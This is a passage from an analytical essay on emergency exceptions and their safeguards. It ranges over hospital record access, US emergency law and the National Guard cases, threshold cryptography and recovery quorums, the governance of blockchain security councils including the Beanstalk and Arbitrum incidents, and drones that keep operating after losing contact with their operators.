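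Having to state a reason did little to restrain users. Hystad cites a study at a large Oslo hospital in which a third of the heaviest users did not choose their reason deliberately. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, tested four hospital trusts in 2014 and found that the software accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason. According to its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, one trust's system also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours whenever one person used the exception.

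None of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, so they would have caught snooping almost by chance. This is understandable because the logs are so long. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each exception in Hystad's log, one month's entries would take about 1,400 hours, or roughly nine people working full time.

Software can narrow the search for snooping, but it may miss much of it. A pilot project in Oslo analysed 7.3 million openings and passed only 29 to managers as possible snooping. In Norwegian surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted to having read confidential information without a professional reason. The surveys covered a longer period than the pilot, but Hystad still thought the gap needed explaining. Logging can also deter necessary reading. In one survey, 5.1% of respondents had at some point avoided reading something they should have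 read because they knew the system would record it.

People still rarely used the emergency route even though the general exception became routine. The extra steps may have discouraged them, or they may have had an easier route for everyday problems. If the second explanation is right, a designer can keep use of an emergency power rare by making sure nobody needs it for everyday problems.

### Sending troops into American cities

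Governments declare emergencies far less often than hospital staff do, but each declaration has much larger consequences. The Insurrection Act, a group of American laws passed between 1792 and 1871, lets the president use the armed forces inside the country. It is the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally bars the army from enforcing civilian law. A state can ask for help against an insurrection, but the president can also act without the state's consent, for example if the president judges that unlawful obstruction makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts. The Act does not require Congress to approve and sets no time limit.

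One reason not to require the state's consent is that a governor who is defying the law could refuse it. In 1957 Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to send soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the governor was blocking the desegregation of a high school.

Under the original law of 1792, the president could call out the militia against people obstructing federal law only after a Supreme Court justice or a federal district judge notified him that the obstruction was too strong for the courts and marshals. George Washington obtained this notice from Justice James Wilson in 1794, before marching against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the requirement the next year.

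The Supreme Court then made the president's judgement very hard to challenge. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman who had refused to report for duty in the War of 1812, argued that no real emergency had existed. Justice Joseph Story wrote for the court that the authority to decide whether an emergency existed "belongs exclusively to the President". He reasoned that if every soldier could demand proof first, the army might act too late, and the proof might reveal state secrets. He expected elections and a watchful Congress to prevent abuse.

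Story's argument is strong against a private who refuses to report for war, because a chain of command cannot work if each member reconsiders the decision. It is weaker against a state government that goes to court, since a judge can hear secret evidence and troops can obey in the meantime. The case also concerned a foreign invasion, which is easier to recognise than disorder serious enough to need soldiers.

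American courts took up these questions again in 2025, when President Trump took control of National Guard troops over the objections of state governors. Rather than the Insurrection Act, he used a law that applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". According to Just Security, he invoked it in California, Oregon and Illinois, and all three states sued.

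Judges disagreed about how far to trust the president's account of the facts. In June 2025 a federal appeals court in the California case held that it could review his decision, but only with great deference. The court let him keep control of the troops. In October Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the Oregon deployment and wrote that his decision was "simply untethered to the facts". She made the block permanent in November, after a trial.

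The Illinois case reached the Supreme Court. The administration said it needed the Guard to stop violence against immigration agents at detention facilities around Chicago, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025).

A district judge blocked the National Guard deployment in Chicago on 9 October, and on 23 December the Supreme Court left that order in force by six votes to three. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), the court thought the law probably does not let a president deploy the Guard where he could not legally send active-duty soldiers.

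The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably refers to the military, not to civilian agents, so it did not have to decide how bad the violence was. Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* traces this reading to a brief by the law professor Marty Lederman and stresses that the ruling was preliminary. A court can therefore decide what facts the law requires, even if a president has the final say on whether those facts exist.

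Trump afterwards announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said he might return "in a much different and stronger form". An appeals court had let the Illinois troops remain under federal control while they were barred from deploying, and in January 2026 the plaintiffs asked it to end that arrangement in a *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026). Just Security notes that the Supreme Court's ruling left the Insurrection Act available, though its reasoning created new obstacles to using the Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, warned that the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more.

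### How Congress lost its vote

Story had relied on Congress to watch the president, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gave Congress a way to do so. A Senate committee had found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the government extra powers during them. The Act let the president declare an emergency but allowed Congress to end it by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

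An immigration case removed this check seven years later. The House of Representatives had used a similar power to overturn an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. Justice Byron White objected that the ruling would also invalidate nearly 200 other provisions. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto.

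The change raised the number of votes Congress needs to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If every member votes, a simple majority is 218 representatives and 51 senators, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 senators.

In 2019, after Congress refused to give Trump all the money he wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency to obtain more. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those majorities would have been enough under the National Emergencies Act as passed in 1976, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

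Emergencies lapse after a year unless renewed, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, can renew them just by issuing a notice. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

### Whether emergencies damage democracy

Lührmann and Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of declining in a given year, for example, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

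The figure does not establish that the emergencies caused the damage. A war or an attempted coup could both prompt a declaration and weaken democracy. A leader who already intended to dismantle democratic institutions might also declare an emergency as one step. In that case, stricter rules would help only if the leader had no equally effective alternative.

Natural disasters offer a somewhat better test, because governments do not choose when they strike. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries' emergency constitutions (the rules on who can declare an emergency and what powers follow). They found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where these rules gave the executive more advantages. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

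They had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries do not adopt constitutions at random, and a state with weak institutions might both give its leader sweeping powers and run poor rescue services. The two studies suggest that self-declared emergencies are dangerous, but neither measures how much safer a country would be with a different rule.

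### Letting one body declare and another act

Under the law of 1792, a judge certified the emergency and the president commanded the troops. The Roman Republic separated the two roles in a similar way. A consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator to deal with a crisis, who served for at most six months. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino 2004) treats this separation as a central feature of the Roman model.

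Under Germany's constitution, the Bundestag, parliament's lower house, declares a wartime emergency, called a "state of defence". The declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all Bundestag members, and the upper house must consent. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. The two houses can end the state of defence at any time, and the chancellor cannot veto their decision.

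Other designs make an emergency harder to prolong. In South Africa a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members and later ones need 60%. Courts can also rule on whether the declaration was valid. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed a stricter rule, under which the vote needed for an extension rises every two months from a majority to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. Unlike the American rule, which lets a minority keep an emergency in force, this would let a minority end one that had become routine.

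Having a separate body declare the emergency works only if that body is independent. A legislature whose members owe their seats to the leader may approve whatever the leader wants. The body also has to remain in place. Under Germany's Weimar constitution, the Reichstag could cancel the president's emergency decrees, but when it did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued new decrees.

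An attack could also stop a legislature from meeting. Germany therefore has a joint committee of 48 members that can declare a state of defence if the Bundestag cannot assemble in time. If an armed attack has begun and no authorized body can act at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack began.

### Faulty sensors and interested declarers

A person who gains power from an emergency has a motive to declare one. They may do so knowing that the facts don't justify it, or may sincerely come to believe what is convenient. Tests cannot easily measure that tendency in advance. Radar errors don't involve such a motive. They come from broken parts, bad software or unusual conditions, as in the nuclear false alarms, and engineers can look for them with test signals.

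A leader has more reason to declare an emergency when the declaration brings more power, whereas a radar's rate of accidental false alarms is the same whether it controls a siren or a missile force. Automatic triggers do not completely avoid this problem, because if a sensor alone can open the bypass, anyone who wants the power, or wants to provoke its use, has a reason to feed the sensor false data.

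Adding a second official helps only if his or her interests are separate from the first's, much like adding a sensor that fails for separate reasons. Three ministers whom the president can dismiss may add little to the president's own judgement.

A system can require both a sensor report and a declaration from someone who does not gain the power before it opens the bypass. Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and an independent panel would wrongly confirm one false alarm in 20. The bypass would then open by mistake about once every 20,000 days, or 55 years. But if the panel also failed to confirm one real emergency in ten, because its members were dead, unreachable or unconvinced, the bypass would stay shut in those emergencies.

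Germany's rule for a sudden attack avoids that failure by not requiring a declaration when nobody can make one. But somebody still has to decide that an attack has begun and that parliament cannot act, and the first to do so may be the chancellor, who would take command.

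## Shared cryptographic keys, recovery quorums and time-locks

Legal limits on emergency powers, such as Germany's, work only while officials and soldiers respect them, but cryptography can enforce a quorum even against people who do not. If a key exists only as separate pieces, a leader who holds one piece cannot use the key, whatever orders he or she gives. Nobody can make an exception, even for a good reason, so designers add recovery routes for lost pieces. A carelessly designed route can become the easiest way to misuse the key.

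### Splitting a key into shares

The simplest way to share a key is to split it in half, as two people could do with the four-digit codes on some early American weapon locks. But someone who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000, and if either person forgets their half, the other must guess it to open the lock.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. To require three holders, a dealer draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each holder a different point on the curve.

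Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, to get the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 is kept. Each holder's share is a point on the curve. The second holder gets (2, 4), for example, because f(2) = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4. With five holders, the shares are (1, 12), (2, 4), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 4).

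Any three holders can recover the secret by multiplying their share values by weights and adding the results. The weight for holder *i* is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other two holders *j*. For the first three holders, the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

**3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17**

Holders 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 6, −8 and 3. They also get 24, and so 7.

Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. The first two, for example, would know only that it equals 24 plus the third holder's number, which could be anything from 0 to 16. Each possibility gives a different secret and fits what they know equally well, so a faster computer would not help. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

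### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's method protects a key only until its first use. Somebody has to combine the shares, and whoever controls the computer that does this can copy the key and use it alone afterwards, even if the scheme requires three of five shares.

Threshold signatures solve this problem. Each holder uses a share to make a partial signature on one particular message, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into a complete one. For a simplified example with the same shares, suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the secret key, and that the message is 5. The correct signature is 7 × 5 = 35, or 1 modulo 17. The first three holders multiply their own shares by 5 and get 9, 3 and 0. Combining these with the earlier weights gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 18, which is also 1 modulo 17, so the holders have produced the correct signature without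 anyone calculating the key, 7.

In this example, anyone who saw the signature could divide by 5 to find the key. Real schemes use an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time. The holders can also create their shares together, so no dealer ever knows the key.

For weapons, the main advantage of a threshold signature is that the holders approve one order at a time. Unlike a permissive action link's code, a signature on one order cannot authorize the next.

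Neither method can verify that the holders understand what they are approving. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing its keys. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the company's own systems signed transactions the thieves had written.

### The election that cryptographers could not count

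In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own election. Members had voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. According to the association's statement, copied in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, this requirement was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

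Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one of the trustees, Moti Yung, lost his part of the decryption key, and the association had to void the election. For the rerun, the association required only two of the three parts and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Turner, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT, reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

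The new rule makes the count much more reliable. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election. The count fails about 5.9% of the time if all three keys are needed, but about 0.1% of the time if two are enough.

In exchange, two trustees can now collude in the way the old rule was meant to prevent. *WTF*, a German report from heise online, called this a slight weakening of security and remarked that the cryptographers had apparently worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out.

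The association described Yung's loss as an honest mistake, but under the old rule a trustee who wanted to block the result could have claimed the same thing, and nobody could have proved otherwise. Under the new rule, no single trustee can block the count, whether by accident or on purpose.

The association could recover by asking its members to vote again, but a government that lost part of a launch key during an attack would have no such remedy. It also could not force its way in, as an American submarine crew could by cutting open a safe, because no tool can reconstruct the missing part of the key.

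### Recovery shares for the internet's root key

A recovery quorum is a second group of holders who can restore or replace a key when the ordinary quorum cannot. A well-known example protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A chain of digital signatures lets computers check that nobody has forged an address, and the chain starts with a single root key.

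ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain name system, keeps the system's root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three of them must normally take part before staff can use the key. Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares. If the devices failed, any five of these seven could rebuild a second key that decrypts ICANN's backups of the root key.

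This recovery route is harder to abuse than the ordinary one because it needs five volunteers instead of three, and those five also need a backup that they do not hold. ICANN can accept a slow and difficult recovery because its existing signatures stay valid for some time, so the internet would keep working while the volunteers travelled.

In April 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling to the signing ceremony. Several mailed the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony online. The staff made enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three. ICANN did not have to lower the quorum, but for one day its employees physically held what the volunteers were supposed to control. The volunteers could still object, but they could no longer stop the ceremony by withholding their keys.

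### When recovery becomes the easy way in

A smaller recovery group can undo the protection of the ordinary quorum. Suppose controlling a force takes five members of a group of seven, but any two members of a separate group of three can replace the key if the first group is unavailable. Unless something checks that the first group is unavailable, two people are enough to take control (*k* = 5, *j* = 2 and *c* = 0 in the first section's count).

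The difference in risk is larger than it looks from those numbers. If an enemy has a 5% chance of corrupting each holder, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least five of seven is about one in 166,000. The chance of corrupting at least two of three is about one in 138. An enemy can approach the recovery group's members at any time, even if the disaster the group was added for never happens.

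A time-lock can repair this. It is an enforced delay between a decision and its taking effect, during which other people can see the decision and cancel it. If the recovery group has to wait seven days, the original holders have a week to object:

| Design | People an abuser needs | Who can block a genuine recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7 quorum, no recovery group | 5 | No recovery is possible |
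| Add a 2-of-3 recovery group that acts at once | 2 | Any two recovery holders |
| Add a seven-day delay; any one original holder can cancel | 5, if somebody is watching | Any two recovery holders, or one original holder |
| Add a seven-day delay; any three original holders can cancel | 5, if enough of them are watching | Any two recovery holders, or three original holders |

Letting a single original holder cancel a recovery gives the best protection against a takeover, but an enemy agent in that role, or an enemy with a stolen key, might block recovery forever. Requiring three holders to cancel prevents one person from doing this. An abuser of the recovery route would then need two recovery holders and would have to keep five of the seven original holders from objecting. That takes seven people, so the ordinary route, which takes five, is easier to abuse.

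This protection weakens in the emergencies that recovery is meant for. If an attack kills four of the original seven, cancelling requires all three survivors, so the abuser has to win over only one of them and the two recovery holders, three people in all. If all seven are dead, nobody can cancel and two people are again enough. That is when the state needs recovery most, and it would have to trust the recovery group completely.

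### Why a veto becomes a duty to watch

Under an ordinary quorum, someone who opposes an action can stop it by doing nothing, but with a time-lock the action goes ahead unless enough people object. An abuser therefore doesn't have to persuade the other holders. It may be enough to act while they are on holiday, jam their communications, or hide one dangerous change among many routine ones.

Optimism is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public ledger. Anyone can challenge a false statement about Optimism's balances through an automatic proof system, but the Optimism Foundation could switch that system off if it had a bug. A security council would then have seven days to reverse any false statement, with the approval of ten of its 13 members.

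The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, a research group that rates such networks, pointed out how the foundation could abuse this. If it bribed four council members to do nothing, the other nine could not reach ten votes, and after a week the foundation could take the money. The ability of four members to block a vote normally prevents the council from doing harm, but here it would have kept the council from stopping the theft. L2BEAT has since tightened its standard so that, bugs aside, pushing through a false withdrawal should require compromising at least 75% of the council.

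The people who can cancel an action also need time to understand it. On 22 May 2026 the foundation behind Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, warned its security council about a fault in the time-lock program. Anyone could have sent a message preventing token holders from carrying out major changes they had voted for. The message would still have had to wait seven days, so the council could have cancelled it. The council installed a fix after about 66 hours, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May.

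The council can move faster. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records that in October 2025 the council repaired another bug just over two hours after the first warning. But even two hours is far too long for launch on warning. If a president has ten minutes to decide, a one-hour time-lock would make the decision take effect too late, while a one-minute time-lock would give others almost no time to understand it and object.

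A time-lock could still protect less urgent decisions about weapons. A government could make officials wait a week before they replace a key holder, change the size of a quorum or appoint a recovery group. The delay would make it harder to set up an abuse in peacetime, but the decision to fire would still need another safeguard.

### The emergency vote at Beanstalk

Beanstalk was a financial project on Ethereum that let its users vote on changes to its program. A proposal ordinarily went through about a week of voting, but an emergency exception to the time-lock allowed it to take effect after one day if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

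Beanstalk gave votes to anyone who deposited money and counted them at the moment of the decision. One large depositor could therefore meet its two-thirds threshold, which would have been demanding if thousands of people had held the votes. In a single transaction on 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, used the emergency rule to approve a proposal that handed over the project's funds, and repaid the loan. The proposal had been submitted the day before. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

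The emergency rule let a two-thirds majority make a quick change whether or not there was an emergency. It required more votes on the assumption that so many people would agree to a quick change only if they had a good reason. But one person could hold the whole two-thirds majority for a few seconds, so in the terms of the first section, *j* was one, not the large number it appeared to be. The rule had no separate trigger, so *c* was zero.

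The attacker's proposal was public for a day, but nobody stopped it. The ordinary one-week period would have given people longer to notice and made the borrowing much harder, because this kind of loan has to be repaid within the same transaction. Counting only votes held since before the proposal would also have blocked that method, even under the one-day emergency rule.

### Emergency councils and provable faults

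Arbitrum and Optimism are rollups, networks that process transactions cheaply and regularly post the results to Ethereum. A proof system is supposed to reject false results. The proof system's code may contain bugs, so most rollups also have a security council that can change the code quickly.

The council is itself a danger, since a group that can repair the program can also rewrite it to steal money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed rating rollups by how far the council can override the proof system. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, describes three stages:

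| Stage | When the council can override the proof system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Whenever a simple majority agrees |
| 1 | Whenever at least 75% agree, for example six of eight, with enough outsiders to block a decision |
| 2 | Only when there is a provable bug |

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* turned the idea into a detailed standard. For Stage 1, the council must have at least eight members, preferably from different companies and countries, and publish their names or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts members of the same organisation as one, because they are not really independent approvers. Base, a network run by the exchange Coinbase, set up such a council in April 2025 with enough outside members to block a decision, according to Base's *Security Council*.

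At Stage 2, the council may act at once only on a fault that the blockchain can verify, so nobody has to trust the council's opinion that an emergency exists. The standard example is two valid proofs that contradict each other. If one shows that Alice has ten coins and the other, from the same transactions, shows that she has none, part of the proof system must be broken. Any other change must give users at least 30 days to withdraw their money before it takes effect.

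Optimism's *The endgame for decentralization in the OP ecosystem is Stage 2* lists another possible trigger. If nobody submits a valid proof for seven days, control passes temporarily to the council. A program can easily check this condition, but a lack of valid proofs is a weaker sign of a fault than a contradiction, because an attacker might be able to cause it by blocking the people who submit proofs.

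A provable-fault trigger largely solves the problem of people declaring emergencies that give themselves power, because the council cannot open the emergency route just by claiming to be worried. But the council also cannot act quickly if every proof system makes the same mistake, since their results would agree and so no fault would be proven. An officer who checks one radar against another has a similar problem if both rely on the same faulty computer.

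The trigger makes users safer only if council members are a greater risk than the bugs it would miss. Suppose each of eight members has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt or having a stolen key. The chance that six or more are compromised is then about one in 43,000. If the chance of a serious bug that the trigger would miss is one in 1,000, a council with broad powers is the smaller risk. But if there is also a one in 100 chance that a single trick would fool all eight members, the council is the greater risk.

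L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a longer explanation of the standard, accepts that this comparison is subjective. It also warns that the stages measure how little users have to trust particular people, not overall security, so a team could reach Stage 2 with an experimental program full of bugs.

People who run these networks disagree about how much the standard should require, including whether a Stage 1 network should have to keep working if its council disappears permanently. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on the forum of the rollup Starknet, argues that this requirement would remove most of the difference between Stages 1 and 2. The post proposes moving the provable-fault rule to a new Stage 3, which would protect against a malicious council. The dispute is partly about labels, but a network that depends on its council for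 ordinary operation could fail if enough members died or lost their keys.

### The Arbitrum freeze and the dispute over it

In April 2026 thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another project on Ethereum, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's security council froze 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council took the money out of the thieves' account by temporarily changing one of the network's core programs. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says only a further decision by token holders could release the money.

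Nine of the council's 12 members voted for the freeze, the minimum the rules required. Council member Griff Green described "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate" beforehand, as quoted in Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*. Speed mattered because the thieves began trying to move and launder the rest of the stolen money within hours of the freeze, according to the news site Parameter.

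A council restricted to provable faults could not have done this, because Arbitrum's proof system was working correctly. The theft had happened elsewhere, and Arbitrum's program treated the money as belonging to whoever held it. The ordinary route would have taken about seven weeks. Stage 2 would probably have cost the victims most of the $71 million, but it would also have protected every other user from a council that can take their money.

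Some replies on Arbitrum's forum praised the result but objected to the lack of rules. The council had published no criteria for when it could take someone's money, and nobody knew whether outside authorities had to ask first. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, called the council's power "effectively unlimited". Another thought the freeze showed that narrow emergency powers work. That seems too generous, because the council's own restraint kept the action narrow. Its power to change the program would have let it do far more.

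Patrick McCorry, head of research at the Arbitrum Foundation, answered that the council's powers had always been visible and that token holders elect its members. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the network had no such powers, but it does not answer the request for criteria, since users can know what a council can do without knowing when it will act. Elections also come too late for someone whose money the council has wrongly taken.

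Lawyers have suggested ways to write stricter rules. In *The Bounded Authority Problem*, jemhs treats the freeze as a test case and discusses listing a council's powers, setting a standard of evidence and making its authority expire. A designer can also give a council less power to begin with. ENS, a service that gives readable names to Ethereum accounts, has a council that can act with four of its eight members but can only cancel harmful proposals. Four corrupt members could obstruct the organisation but not move its money.

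The council soon used its power again, as the commenters had feared. On 2 October 2026 it blocked new programs that use a feature called Stylus because it feared attacks by AI, though existing programs kept working, according to 채's *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (2026). On 30 October, the day after the Binance theft, it repeated the April manoeuvre to freeze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, according to the Taiwanese news report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (蕃新聞, 2026).

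None of these actions looks like an abuse, but each required the council's members to judge whether a danger was serious enough to act on. In April and on 30 October they were responding to thefts that had already happened, and on 2 October to an attack they feared. A provable-fault rule would not have let them make that judgment.

### Releasing what an emergency council has frozen

Arbitrum made it much harder to release the money than to freeze it. The proposal to release the Kelp money, on the voting site Goverland, lists a week of discussion, a week for an informal vote, three days before the formal vote, 14 days of voting, and then at least 18 days of waiting and technical confirmation, for a total of about 49 days. The long delay suits a decision that is hard to reverse, since the new owner could spend the money at once.

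The delay also gave outsiders time to intervene. On 1 May a law firm served a restraining notice for people who had won court judgments against North Korea and Iran. The firm argued that North Korean hackers had stolen the money, so the creditors could claim it. Bankless' *Arbitrum faces restraining order as North Korea victims target seized KelpDAO funds* warned that council members, and even token holders who voted, might be personally liable if they moved the money.

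A court then allowed the vote to continue without deciding who should finally get the money, according to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71M in recovered Kelp ETH*. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, changed their proposal so that Aave LLC would hold the money while the court considered the case. The time-lock had been designed for token holders to watch, but in this case people from outside the network used it.

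An emergency freeze that has no expiry date and must be ended by vote stays in force if too few people vote. In December 2026 the proposal to return the Binance money had 160.6 million votes in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). It needed 150 million, so it passed by only about 7%. If turnout had fallen short, the money would have stayed frozen even if every voter had wanted to return it.

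## Uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators

Arbitrum's security council could debate a freeze because its members could still talk. An armed drone whose radio link fails, a state engineers call lost link, may be unable to receive human instructions and may be seconds away from its target. Somebody has to decide before launch what the drone will do if the link fails.

### What a drone can do when its link drops

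An operator can usually choose one setting or combine several, for example by having the drone circle for ten minutes and then fly home:

| Setting | What happens after the link drops | Who chose the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone flies back to its launch point or to where it last had contact | Nobody, as there is no attack | It may lead the enemy to its operator |
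| Loiter | It circles until contact returns or its power runs low | Nobody | It is easy to shoot down |
| Land | It comes down where it is | Nobody | The enemy may capture it |
| Continue | It attacks a place or object already assigned to it | A person, before the link dropped | The situation may have changed |
| Search and attack | It looks for something that matches a description and attacks it | The software, within limits a person set | It may attack the wrong thing |

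A drone can also continue a mission that does not involve attacking. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute gives a fictional example in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Jamming cuts off a reconnaissance drone, which then visits a preset list of search areas. If its software recognises a piece of equipment on a target list, the drone estimates the coordinates and flies back toward its operator until the link returns. It then reports what it found, and people can decide whether artillery should fire. The same method would work for an attack if the commander had included destroying the equipment in the drone's preset tasks.

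### Why searching for a target is predelegation

A drone set to search and attack has advance authority in much the same sense as Eisenhower's commanders did. Before launch, a commander decides that it may attack certain kinds of target within a set area and time without a further order. If the drone may do this only after losing contact, the loss of contact triggers its authority to attack.

In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, Joey Gagnard describes such an arrangement, though he doesn't call it predelegation. A commander gives the machine a "framework of authority", which might allow it only to watch an area or, in a major war with no civilians nearby, to find and destroy targets there. Gagnard stresses that the commander remains responsible for the result.

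Continuing to an assigned target is different because a person has already decided to strike it. The drone is then more like a shell in flight, but it may fly for much longer, leaving time for civilians to arrive or soldiers to surrender.

In the nuclear cases, a person judged whether the conditions for using the weapon had been met. A British captain with a letter of last resort or an Iranian commander cut off from Tehran could wait if something seemed wrong. A drone's software can check only what its designers have found a way to measure, such as the time, its estimated position and how closely an image resembles a tank. It cannot detect that a ceasefire has begun unless someone has built a test for that. The commander therefore has to make every judgement before launch, without knowing what the drone will find.

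The drone's authority is much more limited in other respects. A small attack drone carries a few kilograms of explosive and can usually fly for less than an hour, so its authority soon expires without anyone having to revoke it. But a commander may launch hundreds of them, and nobody can recall a drone that no longer receives messages.

### Finishing an attack under jamming in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose contact with their operators. Small drones usually need an operator to steer them into the target, so both sides jam the radio link. Corbett writes that drones reportedly account for two-thirds of Russia's daily losses, which gives Russia a strong reason to jam them and Ukraine a strong reason to get around the jamming.

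Caitlin Lee, a drone specialist at the Mitchell Institute, described three options in a 2022 Breaking Defense interview, *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*. Armed forces can accept a vulnerable link, make it more robust, or let the machine make some decisions itself. The war has since produced examples of the second and third. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Corbett mentions pictures of treetops littered with it. Others carry software that can finish an attack without the operator.

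The simplest software of this kind locks on to a target that a person has chosen. The operator marks a vehicle in the video, and the software follows it and steers toward it. If jamming cuts the link over the last few hundred metres, the drone keeps flying toward the vehicle. Software that also selects the target compares the camera's images with the kinds of object it can recognise, then picks an object to attack.

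Ukraine and Russia have both deployed drones with some autonomy, but it is much less clear how often the software selects the target. According to Corbett, Ukraine has reportedly fielded semi-autonomous strike drones to defeat jamming, and has also fielded a lethal autonomous version whose full capability is unknown. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among military systems in use. The Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air before crashing into its target), has been widely used in Ukraine and "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting.

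None of these accounts shows that a drone chose its own target in a particular attack. Corbett gives no count of such attacks, and a crew may leave an autonomous mode switched off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the same loitering munition may need a person's approval on one mission and attack under software control on another. A video of a Lancet hitting a tank may therefore not show whether a person or the software picked the tank.

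Locking on also carries some risk. If smoke hides the marked vehicle as another passes close by, the software may follow the wrong one. The drone would then hit something nobody chose, even though its designers never meant it to select targets.

Mistakes are a bigger problem when the software selects the targets, because it examines everything in the area. Suppose an area contains two enemy tanks and 40 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 90% of tanks but mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On average it will select 1.8 tanks and two civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets will be civilian. With 20 tanks and two civilian vehicles, less than 1% of its targets would be civilian.

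This is why Gagnard's condition that no civilians be present matters so much. But the commander has to predict before launch that none will be. The software's error rate may change too, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

### What the American rules require

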